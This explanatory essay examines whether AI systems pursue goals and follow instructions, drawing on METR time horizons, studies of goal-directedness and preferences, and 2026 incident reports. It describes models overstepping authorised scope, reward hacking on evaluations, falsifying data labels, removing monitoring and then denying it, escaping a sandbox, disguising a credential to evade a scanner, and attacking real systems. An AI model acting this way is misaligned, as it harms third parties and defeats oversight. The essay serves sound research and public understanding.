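METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It publishes newer results on a web page, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the method:

1. METR works out how long each task takes a skilled person. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For the majority of them, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For some of the others, it relies on experts' estimates or on times from quality checks.
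2. The model attempts each task six times, with scaffolding that lets it run commands.
3. Reviewers look for runs that scored well through reward hacking and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone. A model's 50% success rate at its horizon is an average across tasks. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

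| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to METR's page in May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

That is about eight doublings in a little over three years. The last two figures are very uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January, it had timed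 people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

A 50% chance of success is also far below what most people would want from a system they leave unsupervised. In Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours. METR's curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is four hours, k is 1. The curve then reaches 99% at 16/99 hours, or about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so this is only an extrapolation. But it gives an idea of how far apart "can do it" and "can do it reliably" are.

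In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 fell within that easier range, so it was less impressive than the table makes it look. Later progress fell outside that range.

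### What the tasks leave out

Even a perfectly measured horizon would be evidence about a particular kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score most of them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. Drawing partly on METR's own list of limitations, he notes that the tasks involve no other agents, that few require careful use of a limited resource, and that few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. He also criticises METR for using completion times from a small and biased sample of people.

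These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job, but weaker reasons to doubt that the models pursue an outcome while they work. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. To finish, the agent has to notice when a change didn't work and try something else, rather than follow a fixed list of steps. This is what "goal-directed" means here.

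METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so the week is a rough figure.

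The models did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR used only a few tasks of this kind, so the trend is hard to project.

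This matters for the belief that AI systems have no goals because, when a task has a checkable answer, someone else has already decided what counts as success. Choosing which research question is worth asking is closer to setting a goal, and models are still poor at it.

### Agents at work

Companies that build AI use agents heavily, although most of the figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

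OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). Each researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. High spending shows that researchers find agents useful, but it doesn't show that agents work well on their own.

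By OpenAI's figures, its agents succeed 50% of the time on tasks of roughly two hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. The gap is even larger at the 80% success rate Naam uses. He estimates that agents reach that rate on real work tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

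Part of the difference arises because METR's times are for a skilled person who is new to the project, and an expert who knows it could be up to ten times faster. Naam's comparison is also less certain because it relies on predicting new models' horizons from their scores on other tests. Still, a tenfold difference in speed doesn't fully explain a 33-fold gap, so he is probably right that the chart overstates how well agents cope with messy work.

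Two other reports from November also suggest that AI systems are heavily used but not fully capable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks studying AI use at Anthropic, where staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That number comes from interviews and informal polls on the office chat system, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR found that human researchers still controlled the work. At the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

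Other firms have moved more slowly. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up an AI agent in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said theirs had begun experimenting with agents. These are self-reports too, and "agent" can mean anything from a coding system to little more than a chatbot. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, the commentator fasterplease doubted that another record on METR's chart would by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

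The heaviest users of these agents still supply nearly all the direction. Infobae reports that the researchers who did the pre-training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that his idea began to work properly only after Codex suggested a change. In that case, Codex helped achieve an aim that a person had chosen.

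### Holding an aim steady

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Its time horizon can't show which. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two causes by defining goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities for the goal it was given.

The experiments used models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tasks involved finding out about a set of blocks and building with them. The researchers first measured each skill separately, such as estimating the height of a block or carrying out a building plan. From those results they worked out how well the model should do on a task that needs several skills together, if it used them fully. They then compared this prediction with what the model achieved:

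goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random choices) / (predicted score − score from random choices).

Suppose random choices would earn 20 points and a model that used all its skills would earn 80. If the model earns 65, its goal-directedness is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. A weak model that does everything it is capable of therefore scores 1, which can be much higher than the score of a very capable model that takes two careless measurements and starts building.

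Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Their levels were fairly consistent across tasks, and encouragement in the prompt made only a moderate difference. These results lend some support to Grace's expectation that useful systems can stay well short of being maximisers. But the models date from early 2025, before developers had done much of the training on long tasks that produced the later horizons. The measure also covers only assigned goals, so a model with a different, hidden goal would appear only weakly goal-directed.

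An earlier approach doesn't require researchers to know the goal. One obstacle is that, as Karnofsky remarked, one can fit a utility function to any behaviour, so every system counts as pursuing *something*. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) proposed asking whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many simple reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. A robot that walks straight to a door is close to the best possible if reaching the door earns the reward, while one that wanders about isn't close for any such reward. They tested the definition only in toy environments and discussed how to extend it to language models.

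Neither measure covers long jobs in which other aims compete for attention. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a 2025 paper by Rauno Arike and three colleagues, tested this in a simulated stock-trading job. Each agent received a goal in its system prompt and later faced pressure towards a different goal. All the models drifted to some degree. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text), even in the hardest setting. As agents drifted, they also tended to become more likely to continue patterns in the earlier text.

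Drift gives some support to both sides. An agent that loses track of its goal is less likely to carry out a long plan against anyone's wishes, which makes step 3 of the basic argument less of a worry. But it has also stopped doing what its user asked, which is the subject of step 2. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to reduce drift, because customers don't want to pay for an agent that forgets its task partway through.

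### Preferences that nobody trained on purpose

People assigned all the goals discussed so far. *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, is the best-known source of the claim that models also have preferences nobody gave them. The researchers asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives, and then checked whether a single scale of value could account for the answers.

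Their statistical model gives each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Suppose A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and the square root equals 1 for each pair. The formula predicts that a model will choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time. A model that answers at random, or goes round in circles, will not fit any such scale.

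Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences fit a utility function better and were less often circular. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average value of its outcomes, as an expected-utility maximiser would. Some of the values were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If the model would act on this preference, it is a clear case of an aim that nobody chose, since OpenAI presumably never intended it.

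Larger models give more consistent answers about almost everything, including geography, so more consistent answers about value needn't mean that a new kind of motive has appeared. A model that had learned to predict one typical person's survey answers would also be consistent.

The preferences are also fragile. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in a question's format could substantially change the values that models seemed to have. They re-examined GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives by country and found that it arose partly because the model had to choose between two options. When the model could give a neutral answer, it mostly did. Paul Röttger and colleagues had found something similar for political opinions in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Models gave different answers when they could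 reply freely instead of picking from a list, and paraphrasing a question could also change the answer.

Both sets of results can be right. Mazeika and colleagues showed that answers are consistent when the questions share a format, and their critics showed that this consistency often disappears when the format changes. The second finding matters more to whether AI pursues goals of its own, because an agent working on a long project has to keep its aim through much larger changes than the rewording of a survey question.

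A defender of *Utility Engineering* could reply that people certainly have goals, yet their survey answers also change with the wording. That is true, but we know about people's goals mainly from what they do, often at considerable sacrifice, whereas a model gives up nothing by stating a preference between two imaginary outcomes.

### Played goals

*Role play with large language models*, a 2023 *Nature* paper by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, offers another explanation for why a model's preferences change with the wording of the prompt. In their view, a language model plays a character that fits the text so far. The apparent preferences belong to that character, and a different prompt can produce a different character.

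They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object first, but a language model in the same role never has to settle on one. If the user asks for the answer at the end and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits all of the earlier answers equally well. Its stated preferences might work the same way, as answers that suit the conversation without any fixed value behind them.

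This account fits what is known about training. A base model learns to continue text by all sorts of authors, and post-training makes a helpful assistant its usual character. The account also suggests why a model might talk as if it feared being switched off, since its training text contains plenty of fiction in which computers fear this.

Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a goal can cause harm even if a model is only playing a character who has it. An actor who plays a murderer holds a rubber knife, but an AI agent can have real tools. Suppose a model with access to a company's bank account plays an embezzler. The scaffolding carries out the transfer that the character would make, and the company loses the money whether or not the model itself had that goal.

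The two accounts make different predictions. A played goal should come and go with the prompt, so an operator might remove it by changing a few sentences. A held goal should persist under a new system prompt, in unfamiliar tasks and when pursuing it brings no reward. Further training may shrink this difference. If developers reward the same character over millions of tasks, it may become so stable that no ordinary prompt changes it, and the distinction between played and held goals would then matter little in practice.

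### Which version of the belief survives

The strongest form of the no-goals belief, that AI cannot have goals, is false if "goal" has the same meaning as in step 1. AI agents already steer towards outcomes through long series of actions and change their approach when something fails, whether or not they have conscious desires.

The modest form of the claim holds up well. Many AI systems pursue only the task they are given, and none of the experiments above shows a model carrying an aim of its own from one task to the next. Models do sometimes go beyond their instructions or exploit flaws in how they are scored, but that can come from pursuing the assigned task too literally.

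A careful defender of the tool view would claim that even very capable AI will stay near the weak end of Grace's spectrum, and that claim remains open. Today's agents are already past her tidying machine, which never looks for a new way to tidy, because they constantly look for new ways to do their work. Nobody has established whether they will acquire aims that outlast the task as tasks grow from days to months.

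An experiment could test whether an agent will give up points for an aim nobody assigned. Suppose an agent can earn 100 points on a job, or give up 5 of them for extra running time that the job doesn't need. Researchers could offer the same trade in hundreds of unrelated jobs, with different wording and different characters in the system prompt. If the agent's choices varied with the wording, that would favour the view that AI systems are tools. If it kept giving up points for extra time whatever character it was playing, it would have an aim that nobody assigned, which would be strong evidence against the belief that AI systems have no goals. Repeating the test on each new generation of models would show whether models with longer time horizons will give up more points.

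A model might recognise such a test and behave differently, and researchers can only offer trades for things they have thought of. A long run of negative results would therefore make it less likely that the model has goals nobody gave it, but would not rule them out.

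## Do AI systems do as they are told?

An agent with no aims of its own can still do things that nobody asked for. The best models now follow instructions almost every time on everyday work. They do much worse on very hard tasks and when instructions are incomplete, and in a few recorded cases, a model broke a clear ban. Those cases refute the belief that a model cannot do what it was not told to do. The weaker belief, that models usually follow instructions, is true, but how reassuring it is depends on how many agents are running and what they can access.

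### Four ways for an instruction to fail

Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a company's website and tells it to leave the customer database alone. This can go wrong in four ways:

- *The agent misreads the instruction or its situation.* It takes the live database for a practice copy and changes it.
- *Instructions conflict.* A file in the project asks every developer to tidy the database before making changes, and the agent follows the file instead of the user.
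- *The agent keeps to the letter and misses the purpose.* It makes the site faster by deleting all the pictures.
- *The agent understands the instruction and breaks it.* Its reasoning mentions the ban, and it changes the database anyway because nothing else has worked.

Only the last of these is disobedience in the everyday sense. Better wording can prevent many of the others, but it can't do much about an agent that understands an instruction and disobeys it anyway.

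The four can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her much larger real inbox the agent started deleting messages. She told it to stop from her phone, but it continued, and she had to run to her computer to end it.

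Yue's rule seems to have disappeared before the agent broke it, although this looks like defiance. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so scaffolding condenses the earlier parts of a long session, and the rule seems to have been lost in that step. When Yue asked about the rule, the agent replied that it remembered it and had violated it, but this is weak evidence either way, since a language model can produce a fitting reply to an accusation whether or not the rule was in its input when it acted. A lost rule doesn't explain why the agent ignored the order to stop, though.

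Systems other than OpenClaw also forget instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them follow instructions for longer.

### How training produces obedience, and what pulls against it

A base model only continues text, so obedience has to come from post-training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI trains the model on many examples of how to apply the company's written principles, including what common sense requires of an agent. It penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they turn up in training. It also trains the model to wait for the user's approval before certain actions, such as purchases. When instructions conflict, the model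 should put the developer's above the user's, and both above any it reads on a web page.

Training also rewards finished tasks, and on a hard task that can favour a shortcut. The following numbers are only an illustration. Let a pass earn a reward of 1, and let honest work pass with probability s. A shortcut always passes the automatic check, but the developer catches it with probability d and then gives a penalty P instead. The shortcut earns on average

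(1 − d) − d × P.

If the developer catches half of all shortcuts and the penalty is 0.5, a shortcut is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. That makes it better than honest work on a task that honest work solves 5% of the time, but worse on one that honest work solves 90% of the time. If the developer catches 80% of shortcuts, a shortcut is worth 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and honest work is better on every task. A real model learns habits across thousands of tasks and doesn't do this sum for each one. Still, the sum suggests that trouble is most likely on the hardest tasks and wherever cheating is hard to detect.

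OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September because of what it found in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised scope without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model also showed less "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. In the same article, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called the balance between persistence and staying in scope difficult.

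A broken tool and a refused permission both look like obstacles to an agent, but users want it to get round only the first. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model and train it further, rewarding the correct behaviour.

Training a model to be obedient in one way may make it less obedient in another. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI said it was uncertain why this happened, but Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's guess that the cause might be training models to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in material an agent reads.

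### How often models follow instructions

OpenAI tested whether users could get GPT-6 Astra to disregard higher-ranking instructions, and the model kept following those instructions 99.99% of the time. When web pages or other outside material contained planted instructions, it resisted them 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for an earlier model.

Scores like these come from short, artificial contests. The test closest to ordinary use used 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. For each task, the researchers kept the conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new ending, while another model simulated the tools. An automatic monitor graded each ending from 0 to 4 for misbehaviour. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval.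 Neither model received a 4, which means that the misbehaviour is part of a broader plan.

| OpenAI's measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding tasks with a serious flag (level 3) | 0.135% (73) | 0.063% (34) |
| Everyday coding tasks with a milder flag (level 1 or 2) | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Office tasks with a harmful unintended outcome, under the default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
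| Runs that tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Runs that looked for a way round a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |

The first two rows describe everyday work. The other three come from situations that OpenAI designed to be difficult, without its usual layers of protection, so they don't measure how often failures occur in normal use.

More than 99.9% of Astra's everyday tasks raised no serious flag, but the 34 exceptions weren't trivial. In one, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the user wanted an emergency change put live, and Astra altered the safeguard that kept unreviewed code off the live system. OpenAI attributes most of this behaviour to a mixture of eagerness to finish and reading instructions as allowing anything they don't clearly forbid.

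The improvement from Sol to Astra may be smaller than it looks. The monitor judged the models by their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, so the monitor may have missed some of its breaches. Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so suspicion stated in the reasoning doesn't explain the difference, though unstated suspicion might.

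An outside study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of several thousand runs, according to SmarterArticles. That is about 300 times Astra's rate of serious flags, but the two studies counted different things. An agent can exceed its authority without doing anything its user would strongly object to. Serious overstepping is rare, but minor overstepping is common, and the 19.2% is not far from OpenAI's figures for milder flags.

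Models also don't improve with every release. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying in scope. The blogger thezvi, citing OpenAI's own account, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the GPT-6.2 models OpenAI released in November scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### Cheating on tests

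In June 2026, reward hacking made it almost impossible to tell how capable a leading model was. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, the model obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer.

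METR usually marks runs with cheating as failures, which gives a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the runs count as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. If METR leaves them out, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The results differ so much because METR has few long tasks, and removing the runs with cheating left several of those tasks with no data. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

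METR's definition of cheating includes both exploiting a fault nobody mentioned, which follows the letter of the task but misses its purpose, and using a disallowed strategy, which breaks a rule. METR also suspects that the wording of its prompts affects how often models cheat, so some of the cheating may not come from the models' own tendencies.

There was some comfort for METR in how openly Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it. (METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

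Cheating occurs in more than one laboratory's tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its research listing.

Astra did better in a test that OpenAI designed to give it an opportunity to cheat. The researchers took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a collection of computer security challenges, and planted a second copy of the answer in a system outside the task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always failed without taking the shortcut. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on situations built to resemble this one, although Astra's training does penalise cheating in general. The test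 involved only two planted systems, and OpenAI warns that the zero rate doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

### Whether a clear ban stops it

If most failures come from vague instructions, telling a model plainly what it may not do should prevent them. AISI tested this on Astra before its release. It gave the model difficult security challenges in a simulated environment where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

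The ban added only a few words and prevented about 97% of the attacks. This supports the belief that AI systems do as they are told, but the attacks in the two remaining runs show that they don't always.

It is also hard to explain Astra's behaviour as simple confusion when nobody had mentioned the internet. AISI examined runs from a subset likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, and in every one Astra discussed the scope of the task in its reasoning. It tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases. In 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes acknowledging in its reasoning that they were automated. But Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world, and AISI hasn't yet established how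 much this matters.

AISI published further results on September 28. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried an attack through to the end in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and an older model, GPT-5.5, never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. The figure for Astra is more than twice the one in the system card and may come from different runs. The trend across models also conflicts with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Part of the explanation may be that Astra is more skilled, since completing an attack takes skill as well as a willingness to try.

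The system card also reports tests in which OpenAI gave its models office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, with and without a written policy on when to ask for approval. The policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate started much lower and fell less, from 6.8% to 4.3%.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, it did so in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the original rate. Astra often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo doesn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

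*Why is AI doing its own thing?*, a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, describes what seems to be a clear case of an AI system understanding an instruction and disobeying it. Astra was told not to disable monitoring while it modified some software. It removed the monitoring and then denied doing so, although it had acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that the monitoring was gone.

### What happened outside the simulations

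OpenAI's break-ins at Hugging Face and at Australia's Medicare statistics portal are the best-known incidents of 2026. Several others show more clearly which kind of failure occurred, because the developers and testers described in some detail what the systems were told to do.

One case involved the OpenAI model built for very long tasks. During limited internal use, the model worked on a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat system, but the benchmark's organisers ask participants to post theirs publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it and built on it.

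The instructions conflicted, so this wasn't defiance for its own sake. But the word "only" made it fairly clear which instruction should take priority, and a sandbox that blocked outside access should have removed any doubt. Earlier models in the same position had given up on posting because they were less able or less persistent, which looked like obedience.

The same model once tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential and wrote explicitly that it was doing so to keep the scanner from recognising it. OpenAI paused the model, began monitoring whole runs instead of single actions, and later restored limited access. By July 20, OpenAI had seen no further serious circumvention.

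AISI had its own incident in July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, which must have been in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

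The conditions were unusual in several respects:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.
- Some prompts contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. In other runs the agents had everything they needed and still overstepped.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outside systems alone. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but gave no rules for using the internet.

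The agents weren't explicitly told not to deceive strangers. AISI had thought that a model with alignment training wouldn't need to be told. An employee wouldn't either, which is why the wording of a prompt is a weak test of obedience. No list of prohibitions can be complete, and a model that is willing to do anything not on the list is dangerous even if it never breaks a rule.

Anthropic's incidents are the best examples of an agent that misreads its situation. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in six runs, which it groups into three incidents. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but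 they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the environment. The models had their normal safety training, but the extra safeguards of the public versions were off.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued.
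- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself back into believing that everything was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, later realised that the target was real, and stopped.

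Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the facts mostly support it. The models had been told to break into something and given false information about where they were. The exception is Opus 4.7, which had worked out the truth and continued anyway. In two of the four runs, it did so because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

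Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate covers all the runs, including any in which the agent completed its task inside the simulation or never found the open connection, and so had no occasion to go further. To work out how often Claude attacks real targets when it gets the chance, Anthropic would need to count the runs in which a model came across a real system.

All such counts also depend on somebody noticing the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions themselves. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It rated two of those four critical and had discovered them only months after they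 happened. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project, has recorded more than 1,600 reported incidents in 2026, according to Mint. A count of reports grows with the number of agents and with press interest, so it can't show whether agents are becoming less obedient.

### Three breaches a day

An agent can be extremely reliable while a large number of such agents is not. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, each agent takes 100 actions a day, and one action in a million breaks an instruction. The expected number of breaches is

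30,000 × 100 × 1/1,000,000 = 3 a day.

Someone who works with a single agent would wait about 27 years, on average, to see it break an instruction, and would reasonably call it obedient. The company would get through a day without a breach only about 5% of the time, so it could not count on all its agents obeying on a given day, even though each one nearly always does. To have only one breach a year, it would need agents about a thousand times more reliable.

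The real rates are probably higher than in this example. If 30,000 tasks a day carried the same risk as those in OpenAI's replay, Astra would produce about 19 serious flags a day. Most would be like the Slack case, which a company can fix.

A sceptic can fairly answer that people break rules far more often than once in a million actions, and companies survive because they limit what each employee can do and check the results. That works as long as the breaches are small and unrelated. But copies of a model share their flaws, so an unusual situation could set off every copy at once, and the same average of three breaches a day could come as a thousand on one day of the year. Agents can also influence one another. In the AISI incident, an agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

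### Obedience to the wrong person

People could still misuse a perfectly obedient AI system, so developers train their models to disobey in some cases. Astra is supposed to refuse to help users commit fraud or plan a violent attack, and OpenAI counts it as a failure when the model complies.

An agent can also cause trouble by faithfully following instructions from somebody who isn't its user. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, tried 1,810 prompt injections on Astra in settings such as coding and computer use, aiming to make it do things such as leak data or spend money. An attacker allowed 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of success, down from 27.0% against Sol.

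### What would settle it

The claim that AI systems always do as they are told is false, since a single counterexample is enough to disprove it. Sol tried to get around the automatic reviewer in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same action after receiving a message not to.

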